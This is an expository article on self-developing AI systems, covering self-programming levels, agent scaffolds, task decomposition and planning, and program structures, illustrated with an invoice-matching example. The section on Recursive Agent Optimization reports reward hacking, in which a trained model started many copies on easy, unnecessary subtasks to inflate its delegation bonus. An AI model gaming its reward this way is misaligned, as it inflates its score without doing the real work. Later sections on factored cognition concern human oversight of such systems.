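# Self-developing AI systems: splitting a task into subtasks, writing the program for it, and rewriting themselves

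## What a self-developing system is, and how it differs from a tool-using agent

A self-developing AI system takes a task described in ordinary language, splits it into subtasks, writes a program to carry them out and, in some designs, changes its own tools and code. Most such systems now run on a language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of whatever text it receives and has learned from enough text to write working code as well as prose. Researchers have no single name for the field. Some wrote of "self-programming" as early as 2012, while surveys from 2026 tend to use "self-improving" or "self-evolving" agents. These terms overlap but do not mean exactly the same thing.

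Such systems are interesting because they can do work that nobody has programmed in advance. They also raise a safety question, because developers test a system before they release it, and a system that later rewrites part of itself is no longer exactly the one they tested.

Suppose a firm sends out 400 invoices a month, and its customers pay by bank transfer. At the end of each month, the firm has to match the invoices against its bank statement and report unpaid invoices, payments of the wrong amount, and payments that belong to no invoice. It gives this job to an AI system, along with a folder of invoices and the statement as a spreadsheet. The request is one sentence long and leaves many details open, such as what to do when a customer pays three invoices with one transfer, or when a bank fee makes a payment two euros short.

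### Self-programming and its three levels

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) defined self-programming as a system's building of a program that should reach a given goal, using a stock of available actions. The actions are primitive, meaning that the system can perform each one without breaking it down further. For the invoice system, they might include reading a file, asking the language model to pick the amount out of an invoice, comparing two numbers and writing a line to a report. The designers supply the principles for building programs, and the system works out the details as it runs, based on its experience. The definition requires only that the program can be expected to succeed, and checking that expectation is a separate problem.

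The definition has three levels, which differ in how much of the system the process affects. A level-one system writes programs from the primitive actions it already has. Given the invoices, it would write a task program (the program for the user's task, not the system's own code) that goes through the folder, extracts each invoice's number, date and amount, looks for a matching payment, and lists the invoices and payments left unmatched.

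A level-two system also creates new primitive actions. Suppose forty of the invoices are in Swiss francs and the statement is in euros. The system would write a currency converter that looks up the rate for the payment date, add it to its set of actions, and call it by name again next month.

A level-three system can also change the principles it follows when writing programs and creating actions. If its matching programs had mishandled combined payments for several months, it might change its own instructions so that it first tests every program it writes, for this firm or anyone else, on old data with answers that a person has confirmed.

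The boundary between levels one and two is less firm than these examples suggest. Thórisson and colleagues noted that whole programs can serve as actions, and that what counts as an action depends on which layer of the machine one considers. The currency converter consists of ordinary Python commands, so at the Python layer the system has only combined old actions, but it has gained a new action at the layer where it plans its work. A workable test for a new action is whether later programs can call the converter as a single step.

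Higher levels make a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. Thórisson and colleagues warned that the ability to self-program guarantees no advantage. Without strong principles to guide it, a self-programming system is worse off than a conventional one, because its performance can go wrong in more ways. They still argued for building such systems, because a hand-written program is likely to fail when its environment changes in ways its programmers did not foresee, as when the firm's bank rearranges the columns of its statement.

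Machine learning in general does not count as self-programming, because a learning algorithm can adjust a program's parameters without composing any program from actions. So further training of the language model behind the invoice system would not be self-programming, even if it improved the matching.

Automatic programming, which generates code from a precise, high-level statement of what a program must do, falls outside the definition for a different reason. If that specification already covers everything the system will do, producing the code is translation, much as a compiler turns a programming language into machine instructions. If the firm had written a rule for every combined payment, bank fee and misspelt reference, a system that turned those rules into code would have composed nothing of its own. The one-sentence request leaves those decisions to the system. Requests in ordinary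 language are seldom complete, so much of the code-writing that language models do meets the definition, but the same model falls outside it when someone supplies a full specification.

### Model weights and scaffold

The systems that Thórisson and colleagues had in mind composed their programs by search, logical inference or simulated evolution. In current systems a language model does the composing, and it needs a good deal of machinery around it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair:

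A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. Σ is the scaffold (many developers call it the harness), which connects the model to the outside world. It consists of prompts (p), memory and the rules for storing and retrieving it (m), tools and the means of calling them (T), and other control logic such as scheduling or safety constraints (g). In the invoice system, p might contain the instruction to report doubtful matches separately, and m might contain a note that one customer always pays late. T might contain the file reader and the currency converter, and g might contain a rule that the system may read the bank account but never make a payment from it.

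The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that lasts must be stored in the scaffold or the weights. During a task, the agent also holds a temporary state, such as its current plan and intermediate results, which it typically discards at the end. We can therefore test for self-modification by checking whether a change outlasts the task. Suppose the system notices, halfway through the folder, that one customer writes the month before the day, and reads the remaining invoices accordingly. If it keeps this observation only in its temporary state, next month's run starts without it. If it writes the observation to memory, it has changed Σ, and the next run starts with it. Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for such lasting changes, and they require that the signal leading to them come from the agent's own activity.

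They also distinguish two kinds of skills, which are routines that an agent keeps and reuses. An object-level skill acts on the task, as the currency converter does. A meta-level skill acts on the agent's own configuration, for example by writing a new tool or rewriting a prompt. Because the agent stores its meta-level skills in the same configuration they edit, it can also use them to edit one another, and so change how it improves itself. This distinction corresponds fairly well to the step from level two to level three.

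Changes to the scaffold are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which take more computation and affect the agent's behaviour across all its tasks. Ren and colleagues count both as self-improvement. The vocabulary of 2026 is therefore broader than that of 2012, because it includes agents that modify themselves by retraining their models on their own experience, which is not self-programming.

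### When a change counts as a change to the system

Most of the code that a program-writing system changes is not its own. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, distinguishes the artifact an agent produces for the user from the agent's own reusable configuration. An agent must meet all four of the survey's criteria to count as self-evolving.

The criterion of target requires that the change affect an identifiable component of the agent. Repairing a bug in the invoice program does not meet it. Neither does the search performed by AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for better algorithms among many candidates. Zhou and colleagues class this search as task solving because it improves the algorithm rather than the agent.

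The criterion of source requires that the system generate the change from its own experience and feedback. Feedback often comes from a test suite, a set of automatic checks that each run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A person may still approve or reject what the system proposes, but if an engineer rewrites the prompt on her own initiative, the system has not developed itself.

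Reuse is a separate criterion because agents can store far more than they ever consult. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of EvoMap, a network through which agents share such components. It found that agents never reused 98% of more than 1.5 million items.

Last comes improvement: the agent must do better with the change than without it, under comparable conditions. Zhou and colleagues write the expected gain as

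ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

where A is the agent before the change and A′ the agent after it, q is a task from the range in which the change is supposed to help, B is a budget that both versions share, and s is the score. For the invoice system, this means giving the old and the new version the same statements and the same computing time, and averaging the difference over many months of accounts. Researchers usually measure s on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks should be held out, which is to say that the system has had no access to them while it was improving. Success on the task that gave rise to the change is no substitute. A program that handles January correctly may have led the system to store a rule that spoils February.

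Agents can meet the other criteria and still get worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite skills, which were documents where experts had explained how to do a kind of work. The models had no task, trial run or judgment to learn from. When agents used the rewritten skills, every model did worse on every benchmark, including an average drop of 15 points on SkillsBench after thirty rounds. The rewriting made the documents more like what the model would have written unaided, and the expert knowledge that the model would not have supplied was lost first. When the experimenters restored that knowledge, the agents recovered much of the loss.

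Those rewrites did not draw on experience, so they also fail the source criterion, and the result is not evidence against all skills that agents write for themselves. *SimSkill* (Bie, 2026) reports a better result in traffic simulation. Its agent looks for gaps in its own abilities, sets itself tasks in the simulator, verifies its solutions and stores what it learns as memory and reusable procedures, while the model's weights stay fixed. Its rate of verified completion rose by up to 25 percentage points on two held-out benchmarks, although the memory did not help every model. The two studies differ most obviously in feedback, but also in domain and method, and neither shows how much of the gap in results is due to feedback.

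### Five kinds of system compared

A tool-using agent is a language model in a loop that chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. Given the invoices, it would open one, read the amount, search the statement and note the outcome, then repeat this for each of the others. Thórisson and colleagues did not count reactive systems, such as robots whose behaviours each start under a fixed condition, as self-programming. Their reason was that the environment determines the order of the behaviours, and the robot generates no program that it could use again. A tool-using agent has much more discretion than such a robot, but it too finishes without a program to run again next month, leaving a report and a log.

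A coding agent is a tool-using agent for software development, whose actions include searching files, editing code and running tests. It differs from a level-one system mainly in that it delivers code as its product, whereas a level-one system writes code to get some other task done. A coding agent that writes an invoice matcher and then runs it on a firm's accounts does both.

| System | Who or what fixes the order of steps | What remains after the task | What a person can inspect beforehand | What can change |
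|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | The model, one action at a time | The result and a log | Instructions, tools and permissions, but not the steps | Temporary state only |
| Coding agent | The model, one action at a time, while it writes the code | New or edited code in the user's project | The code before anyone runs it, but not the agent's own steps | The user's software |
| Level one | The task program, which the system writes before the run | The result and the task program | The task program, except for what its calls to a model will return | The task program |
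| Level two | The task program, which may call new actions | Also the new actions | Also the code of each new action | Also the set of actions |
| Level three | The task program, under rules that the system may have revised | Also the revised rules | Also each change to the rules, if the system has to wait for approval | Also the rules for writing programs and creating actions |

The column on inspection probably matters most to the firm. An accountant who supervises a tool-using agent can read its instructions and restrict its tools, but learns the steps only as they happen or from the log. A level-one system writes a program that somebody can read before it runs on the accounts. The firm can also test the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no access to real files or the network. However, if the program uses the language model to decide whether a garbled payment reference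 means one invoice or two, a reader can see that the model will make this decision but not what it will decide.

Human designers can fix the order of steps in advance, so the system does not have to devise it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Agentless, a software-repair tool that always locates the fault, writes a repair and then validates it, and that achieves results competitive with those of agents that choose their own steps. Self-programming is most useful where nobody knows a good sequence in advance, or where the good sequence differs from one task to the next.

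### Where the line blurs in 2026

Products on the market in 2026 fit more than one row of the table. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a feature called dynamic workflows at the end of May, according to *Claude Code团队成员亲述* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology report. *Dynamic workflows* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the model ordinarily decides turn by turn what to do next, and every intermediate result accumulates in the text it is working from. In a dynamic workflow, the model instead writes a script that sets which agents start, in what order, and what happens to their answers. Separate software runs the script, and each agent sees only the instructions that the script passes to it.

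GitHub's Copilot followed in October. Sizikov (2026), in *Dynamic Workflows*, gives a developer's reasons for wanting the feature: agents follow instructions well but still fail occasionally, and users had no good way to share or reuse improvised coordination between them. For the invoices, the script would loop over the 400 documents and start an agent only where a payment needed judgment. By the 2012 definition, this is level-one self-programming, because the input is a goal and a set of actions, including starting another agent, and the output is a program. Both descriptions come from practitioners' blogs, which are good evidence of how the feature works but weak evidence of how often the model writes the right script.

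Deployed agents have also begun to keep what they learn. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every Claude Code session starts with an empty context. By default, though, the agent writes notes about things like build commands and the user's preferences, and later sessions on the same project load the beginning of those notes. The notes only inform the model, so a user who wants to rule out an action needs a separate control.

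Google has been more cautious with its coding agent, Gemini CLI. In *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature that users have to switch on, a background agent reads transcripts of past sessions and drafts memory changes and reusable skills. Drafts take effect only after the user approves them. Nous Research's open-source *Hermes Agent* creates and reuses skills, which are procedures. Nous Research says the agent writes them when it solves hard problems.

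How far these features move a product up the levels depends on what the product stores. An agent that stores only notes, such as one about a late-paying customer, remembers more but can't take any new actions. A skill comes closer to level two, most clearly when it includes a script that later programs can call.

Zhou and colleagues surveyed fourteen products as of September 2026 and sorted them by the deepest component that each can lastingly change. They divide the scaffold into assets, meaning memory, skills, tools and context, and architecture, meaning the code and configuration that control execution. Eleven products change only assets. Three can change the architecture, though one is classified this way partly because of features its maker has announced. None has documented lasting changes to model weights that come from a user's own project. They say this is because people can read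 a memory file, restrict it to one project and delete it, whereas a change to the weights affects many unrelated behaviours, and undoing it means restoring an earlier version of the whole model.

The architecture group comes closest to level three. DeepSeek Harness, for example, lets developers or agents test a component in the running system and save the resulting combination of components for later sessions. Research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own source code, go further. Products were listed if they had a documented way to retain state, without proof that the retained state helps, so a listed product may not meet the improvement criterion.

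Levels therefore describe a particular piece of work better than they describe a product. In one afternoon, the same agent may investigate a single late payment by choosing actions one at a time, write a script for the monthly 400, and store a note on how the bank formats its dates. To know what it is relying on, the firm needs someone to read the script before it runs and the note before next month's session loads it.

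## Breaking a task into subtasks

Before a system can write a program for the 400 invoices, it has to divide the job into parts. Decomposition replaces a task with subtasks that together complete it. Researchers in automated planning studied this for decades before language models could do it. Their main account, the hierarchical task network (HTN), is still a good starting point because it shows what a split consists of and what can go wrong with it.

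### Hierarchical task networks

HTN planners have existed since the 1970s, but for a long time there was little theory about what they could and could not do. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gave a formal account built on tasks, operators and methods. Tasks are either primitive, like the actions in self-programming, or compound, which means the system has to break them down. Each primitive task has an operator, which lists the conditions that must hold before the task runs and the changes the task makes. Each compound task has one or more methods, each of which gives a set of subtasks that together accomplish the task, and constraints on their order and on what must be true before, between or after them.

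A small network for the invoices might look like this:

| Compound task | Method | Order of the subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the month | Read the invoices; read the statement; match the remaining invoices; list the leftover payments; write the report | Both readings come before the matching, and the rest follow in sequence |
| Match the remaining invoices | Match the next invoice; match the remaining invoices | As listed |
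| Match the remaining invoices | Do nothing, if no invoice remains | None |
| Match the next invoice | Find one payment with the same reference and amount; record the match | As listed |
| Match the next invoice | Find a transfer that covers several of the customer's invoices; record the match | As listed |
| Match the next invoice | Record the invoice as unmatched | None |

The planner starts with "reconcile the month" and replaces it with its five subtasks. It then repeatedly picks a compound task from the list and replaces it using one of that task's methods, until only primitive tasks remain. Finally, it looks for an order, and for particular invoices and payments, that satisfy every constraint. The operator for recording a match could require that the payment is unused and then mark it as used, so that no valid plan uses the same payment in two matches.

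Older, STRIPS-style planners work from a goal instead and accept any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Given the goal that no invoice remains open and an action for cancelling invoices, such a planner could cancel the unpaid ones. An HTN planner accepts only plans that it can derive from its methods, so the firm can rule out cancellation by leaving it out of the methods. Erol and his co-authors give the example of a traveller with no driving licence, who could in principle get to New York by learning to drive. Whoever writes the methods can exclude that plan.

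### When a planner can tell whether a plan exists

Erol and colleagues proved that if methods can be written without restriction, no algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether it has a plan. A planner that tries every decomposition in turn will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. The result holds even when the tasks contain no variables, no method has more than two subtasks, and every method fixes the order of its subtasks.

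The result is surprising because the world in such a problem has only finitely many states. In STRIPS-style planning, that makes the question decidable, because any plan that visits the same state twice can be shortened to one that doesn't, so there are only finitely many plans to check. A compound task, however, may require visiting the same state many times, so the planner can't discard the longer plans.

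The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings by replacing symbols with other symbols. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such grammars, whether they have a string in common. Erol and his co-authors turned each grammar into a compound task, each rule into a method and each letter into a primitive task. They chose the operators so that the two tasks must take turns, and the second must produce the same letter the first just produced. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars share a string, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists would also solve the grammar problem, which no algorithm can do.

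The trouble comes from two compound tasks that can both keep expanding while their steps interleave. Each of the restrictions that make the question decidable removes part of that combination:

- In an acyclic network, no task can lead back to itself, so every expansion ends after a limited number of levels.
- In a totally ordered network, the subtasks of every method and the tasks in the initial request all have a fixed sequence. One task finishes before the next begins, and nothing interleaves.
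- In a regular network, each list of tasks contains at most one compound task, with a fixed place relative to the others, so the planner has only one expansion to keep track of.

Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, worked out how hard the decidable cases are and extended those cases to tail-recursive networks, where a task may lead back to itself only through the last subtask of a method. The invoice network is tail-recursive because "match the remaining invoices" repeats only as its own final step. For problems without variables, they also bounded the number of unfinished tasks a planner must hold at once if it works through the steps in order. With k tasks at the start, at most r subtasks per method and h levels, the bound is k · r^h in general, but only k + r · h if all tasks and subtasks have a fixed order. For one starting task, five subtasks per method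 and four levels, the bound is 625 in general and 21 with a fixed order.

Decidable problems can still take a long time to solve. Alford and colleagues showed that, even without variables, the solving time for totally ordered problems with unrestricted recursion can grow exponentially with problem size. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* describes another way to restore decidability, which is to let the planner add tasks that no method called for. But the firm would then lose some of the control that made methods attractive, since the planner could insert the cancellation that the firm had left out.

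These worst-case results matter little for routine tasks such as matching invoices. They matter more for a system that invents its own methods, because they rule out a general check on whether an arbitrary set of methods can ever produce a plan. Designers therefore have to restrict the methods or cap the search. Many language-model systems cap the number of levels, which guarantees that the splitting stops, but a failure at the cap does not show that the task was impossible.

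### What makes a good split

A system can divide the same task in many ways. A division is useful only if completing all the subtasks completes the task, each subtask is within the ability of whatever will solve it, and the output of each subtask fits the input of the next.

Suppose the system plans to read both files, match each invoice to a payment and report the invoices left over. Even if every subtask finishes without error, the report will omit payments that belong to no invoice, because no subtask looks for them. Somebody has to compare the whole list of subtasks with the original request, since testing them one at a time would not reveal the gap.

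A solver can fail on combined payments even when the list is complete. If a transfer carries no reference and thirty invoices are open, it might cover any of more than a billion combinations of invoices. A language model that has to pick the right combination in a single reply will probably guess. A short search program does much better, particularly if an earlier subtask has narrowed the candidates to one customer's invoices. So a subtask that one solver can handle may be far too hard for another.

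The handover between subtasks can also fail. For example, one subtask extracts "the amount" from each invoice and returns the figure before tax, while the next compares "the amount" with what the customer paid, which includes tax. Each subtask matches its description, but the program reports a mismatch for almost every taxed invoice. An accountant who read either piece of code alone might see nothing wrong.

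HTN theory covers only some of this. Whoever writes a method asserts that its subtasks are sufficient, and the operators' conditions express much of how the subtasks must fit together. But the theory assumes that each primitive task can be done, because it always succeeds when its conditions hold. A call to a language model can fail even then, and much of the recent research on decomposition is about how to deal with such failures.

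### How language models split a task

An HTN planner needs a person to write its methods, but a language model can propose them as needed, using what it has learned about how people do such work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, distinguishes approaches that split the task before acting from those that split it while working.

A person can read a full plan, like a task program, before the work starts, and planning ahead can also save time. LLMCompiler, one of the systems Qi and colleagues describe, draws up a graph of function calls and runs independent calls in parallel. In the invoice example, it could read the statement and the invoices at the same time. But a full plan relies on guesses about things the system has not yet seen, such as how many transfers lack a reference.

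*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only when necessary. An executor, an ordinary tool-using agent, first attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner, also a language model, divides the task into a few steps, typically three to five. The planner joins the steps with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if any one is enough, as when a lost object might be in either of two rooms. Each step then goes through the same procedure, down to a fixed maximum depth.

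With GPT-3.5 as the model, ADaPT completed 44% of tasks in a simulated web shop and 52% in a crafting game where players make items out of other items. ReAct, a standard tool-using agent, completed 32% and 19%. A version that planned once at the start and never revised the plan completed 17% and 27%, so in the shop a fixed plan was worse than no plan. ADaPT also split tasks into more levels when recipes were deeper. Successful runs used an average of 1.9 levels for recipes of depth two and 2.8 for recipes of depth three.

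The method depends on the executor detecting its own failures. Prasad and colleagues found that its judgments of whether it had succeeded were close to the true results in their environments, where the text returned after each action makes most failures obvious. An executor that matched an invoice to the wrong payment would get no such signal. It would report success, so the planner would not split the task.

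### Handing the planning to a planner

Language models can also pass the search for a plan to software that does it reliably. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the planning domain definition language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A person writes a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects. The language model reads a request in plain English and writes a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions, and the model translates the result back into English.

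Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on twenty problems in each of seven robot domains. In block stacking, the combination found the shortest plan for 90% of the problems. GPT-4 alone found it for 15%, or 30% if longer correct plans count. In crate moving, the figures were 85% and 0%, and in floor-tile painting neither approach solved any problems. The combination needed one worked example of a problem file for each domain, and without it the success rate was zero in all seven. In a sample file written without an example, GPT-4 invented a term that was not in the domain file and omitted that one block stood on the table.

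These numbers describe a model from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model gains from a planner. The division of labour is still attractive because many classical planners guarantee that any plan they return is correct for the files they received. The remaining risk is that the files are wrong. If the problem file omits the bank fee that left a payment two euros short, the planner will return a plan that is correct for the file but not for the actual month. Language models may also be able to write part of the domain file. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write actions to complete one.

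### Delegating to copies of the same model

The systems described so far use models that nobody trained to split tasks. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (May 2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to do this. Their agent writes short Python programs, which can call a function that starts another copy of the agent on a subtask. The copy begins with an empty context, without the text its parent has accumulated, and can start further copies. A parent can run its copies one after another or all at once, and it combines their answers in ordinary code.

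Training works by trial and reward. An agent with task X receives

R(X) = s(X) + λ · (average of s(c) over the subtasks c that it delegated)

where s is a score between 0 and 1 for how well an agent did its own task, and λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. Suppose λ is 0.4, and an agent splits the month into four weekly batches. If three of the four copies succeed and the agent gets the month right anyway, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. In practice Gandhi and his co-authors needed the bonus on only one of their three benchmarks, and set λ to zero on the others.

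Using the average turned out to be important. A separate test with λ set to 0.4 replaced it with the number of successful subtasks, and the model learned to start many copies on easy and unnecessary work. The bonus grew, training slowed, and success on the actual tasks eventually collapsed. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

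The trained agents did well on the two benchmarks where λ was zero. On a harder version of the crafting game, a single agent with room for about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) solved 24% of the tasks, and the delegating agent solved 95%. Much of that gap came from the single agent's limited memory, since each copy of the delegating agent has a fresh context. Even with enough room for every task, the single agent solved 73% and the delegating agent 96%. On the hardest tasks, which were longer than any in training, the single agent solved 20% and the delegating agent 88%. Delegation also raised the success rate from 24% to 40% on fifty held-out tasks from DeepDive, a set of research questions that require a chain of web searches.

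Whether delegation saved time depended largely on how many subtasks could run in parallel. In the crafting game, agents ran 83.9% of their delegated subtasks in parallel. On the hardest tasks that both kinds of agent solved, delegation was 2.5 times as fast, although it took nearly three times as many steps. On DeepDive, each search depends on the answer to the one before, so agents could run only 1.6% of the subtasks in parallel, and delegation was about 18 times slower. The invoice job is closer to the crafting game, since most invoices are unrelated.

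### Fitting the split to the solver

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested more directly how much a split depends on who or what will carry it out. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) uses small tasks in which the system gets inputs with their desired outputs and has to find a program that turns one into the other. One task turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. A decomposer model proposes an intermediate list, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a synthesizer model writes the piece of program that should produce it.

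One of their experiments tested three ready-made language models on 200 such tasks, with and without splitting. Splitting raised the number solved from 5 to 15 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15 to 20 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but lowered it from 14 to 12 for Qwen2.5-14B. These are small models, each count comes from a single run, and a drop of two tasks could easily be chance. Still, no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, so splitting did not make up for a solver that could hardly write programs in the required form.

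The main experiment used small models trained from scratch. A decomposer is usually trained to imitate the intermediate lists in the reference solutions. Such a decomposer might propose [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which matches the reference in three of five places. But no single operation available to the synthesizer can produce that list, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers. Zenkner and colleagues therefore added a reward for the decomposer that increases with the probability the synthesizer assigns to the correct piece of program when given the proposal.

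On the Deepcoder benchmark, the decomposer trained only by imitation matched the reference list in 79.2% of steps, and the synthesizer wrote the correct piece of the program in 73.0%. With the added reward, the decomposer matched the reference in only 31.7% of steps, but the synthesizer did so correctly in 87.2%. The share of whole tasks solved rose from 66.5% to 73.6%, and from 33.3% to 40.7% for programs longer than those in training. The reward made no difference on a benchmark of text-editing tasks where the order of the steps is fixed. This supports the explanation, because the decomposer had no alternative splits to choose from.

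Reference splits still work well. When the synthesizer received the reference lists, it solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either trained decomposer. However, the adapted decomposer solved about 63 of 2,000 tasks on which the reference lists failed. An imperfect decomposer therefore does better if it takes the solver into account, and even a perfect imitation of the reference would occasionally be the wrong choice.

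*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) looks at the tools available to the solver. Its test environment, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday applications with 457 tools in total. A system that reads every tool description fills its context with irrelevant text, while one that picks a few tools at the start may leave out one it needs. TaReD arranges the tools in a tree that runs from broad functions to single operations. The agent explores the branches relevant to its task and uses what it finds to decide where to divide the work. It reads a tool's exact requirements only when it is ready to call that tool. If a subtask fails, control returns to the parent task, which can revise the rest of the plan.

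All the systems in the comparison used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld's hardest set of tasks. The last column counts a scenario only if the system completed every variant of it.

| System | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed in every variant |
|---|---|---|
| TaReD with its tree of tools | 69.3% | 48% |
| TaReD with a fixed selection of tools | 51.3% | 32% |
| ReAct | 51.3% | 26% |
| ADaPT | 46.7% | 22% |
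| Plan-and-Solve, which plans everything in advance | 29.3% | 16% |

The reported gain of up to 40 percentage points is over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest system. The gain over ReAct is 18 points. The three rival systems had to choose their tools once, at the start, so the comparison partly measures access to tools. When Mao and colleagues imposed the same limit on their own system, it completed exactly as many tasks as ReAct, which does not split tasks. Letting it look up missing tools in the documentation raised its completion rate to 58.7%, and the tree added the rest. Splitting by itself therefore seems to have contributed little here, and most of the benefit came from knowing what the tools could do.

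ADaPT's result is a useful correction to the 2023 figures, because splitting after a failure did slightly worse than not splitting when the model was much stronger and the environment had far more tools. Mao and his co-authors attribute this to missing tools and to errors in passing results between subtasks. For example, breaking "convert the payment to euros" into smaller steps does not help an agent that can't look up exchange rates.

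### Whether splitting makes work easier to check

Decomposition may also help people supervise a system. Factored cognition is the hope that people can check work in small subtasks when they could not judge it as a whole. For example, an accountant can decide in a few seconds whether a proposed match between one invoice and one payment is right, even if she can't check a report covering 400 invoices and a month of payments all at once.

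Suppose that, starting from the smallest subtasks, someone confirms at every split that each subtask's answer is right and that the answer to the larger task follows from those answers. The final answer is then right too, however large the task, and no one has to understand all of it at once. If this works in practice, supervision could keep up with systems whose finished work no single reviewer could check.

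Some of the evidence is encouraging. Gandhi and his co-authors found that agents solved 89% of the tasks in the crafting game when training scored each copy on its own subtask, and 79% when every copy received the score of the overall task. They also tested agents on transcripts of role-playing games that were too long for the agents to read in one piece during training. Agents that learned to divide a transcript among copies reached an average score of 0.32, against 0.20 for a single agent. Neither experiment had human checkers. An exact program scored the subtasks in the crafting game, and another language model scored them for the transcripts. The results show that small pieces can be easier for a machine to do and to score, which is weaker than the claim about people.

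The full argument also assumes that somebody checks everything. If 4 of the 400 matches are wrong and the accountant examines 40 at random, she will miss all four about 65% of the time. So she can't vouch for the whole report, even though each match is easy to judge. Automatic checks can check more of the work, and for some programs a proof about the whole program can replace sampling.

Critics object that some tasks do not split into independent steps. In a DeepDive question, the third search is useful only if the second found the right person or place. Delegation still improved results on DeepDive, so splitting can help even when steps depend on each other. But a reviewer who checks only the third step may approve its answer without noticing that the second step found the wrong person or place.

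Subtasks can also interfere with one another even when each result looks right. Suppose the system gives each week's invoices to a different copy, and two customers with similar names each owe €1,000. Only one has paid, but two copies match the same transfer to different invoices. Each match has the right amount and a plausible name, so a person checking them separately would accept both. A shared record of used payments prevents this, as the operator in the HTN version did, but only if somebody anticipates the problem. This fits Erol and colleagues' conclusion that interactions among compound tasks are the hardest part of HTN planning.

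In the solver-aware experiments, the decomposer moved away from the reference steps as it adapted to its solver. On the tasks that only it could solve, fewer than 2% of its Deepcoder programs matched the reference program. Zenkner and his co-authors did not measure whether people could follow the new steps, and in their setting a computer can check any finished program against the examples. But for work with no such test, the split that works best for the solver may not be one a reviewer can follow. A firm that relies on its accountant to check each stage may have to choose subtasks she would recognise, even if the system would get slightly more invoices right with different subtasks.

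## Writing the program and the tools it calls

Once the system has a list of subtasks, it needs a program to carry them out. The same plan can become several kinds of program, depending on when the language model takes part. The model can write a complete script that runs without it, or one that calls it at certain points. It can also write a few lines at a time and look at each result before writing more, or write code that starts further copies of the model on pieces of the input.

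| Kind of program | Model calls for a month of invoices | Result of a second run on the same files | When something unexpected turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None during the run | Identical | The script stops or gives a wrong answer unless its code covers the case |
| Script with model calls | Easy to estimate, such as one per invoice and one per unclear payment | Same steps, but the model's answers may differ | The model can interpret odd wording, but only where the script asks it to |
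| Code written piece by piece | One per piece of code, with the total unknown in advance | The model may write different code | The model sees the error or odd result and can change its approach |
| Code with recursive calls | As above, plus at least one for each part of the input passed to a copy | Both the code and the answers may differ | The model can change its approach, even if the input is too long to read at once |

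A fixed script may be enough for the firm in an ordinary month. If all the invoices follow one template, a few lines of pattern matching can find each invoice's number and total, and the firm needs the model only to write or repair the script. But a change in the input can lead to wrong results without causing an error. If the bank swaps the columns for the booking date and the payment date, the script will probably run to the end and use the wrong dates.

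### Calling the model at chosen points

The program below uses the model to read the invoices and to judge payments that do not match exactly. Ordinary code does the rest.

```
payments = read_statement("march.xlsx")
invoices = [ask_model("Extract number, customer, total with tax", f) for f in folder]

for inv in invoices:                          # exact matches first
    for p in unused(payments):
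        if p.reference == inv.number and p.amount == inv.total:
            record_match(inv, p); break       # marks the payment as used

for inv in unmatched(invoices):               # the rest need judgment
    options = [p for p in unused(payments) if similar(p.sender, inv.customer)]
    choice = ask_model("Which payment, if any, is for this invoice?", inv, options)
    if choice in options:
        record_match(inv, choice)

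write_report(unmatched(invoices), wrong_amounts(invoices), unused(payments))
```

If 360 invoices match exactly, this program calls the model 440 times, 400 times to read the invoices and 40 times to judge the others. Before the run, the accountant, or a colleague who reads code, can check that no payment can count twice and that the program ignores any payment the model invents that is not on the list. They may also notice that when a customer pays three invoices with one transfer, the program will probably assign the transfer to the first invoice, report a wrong amount, and wrongly list the other two as unpaid.

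Separate calls also let a program repeat only the step that failed. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this saves by comparing a single prompt containing the whole task, a fixed sequence of subtasks, and a "runtime-structured" program. In the last of these, ordinary code checks the format of each answer and uses the result to decide what to do next. A malformed answer never reaches later steps, and the program retries only the subtask that produced it.

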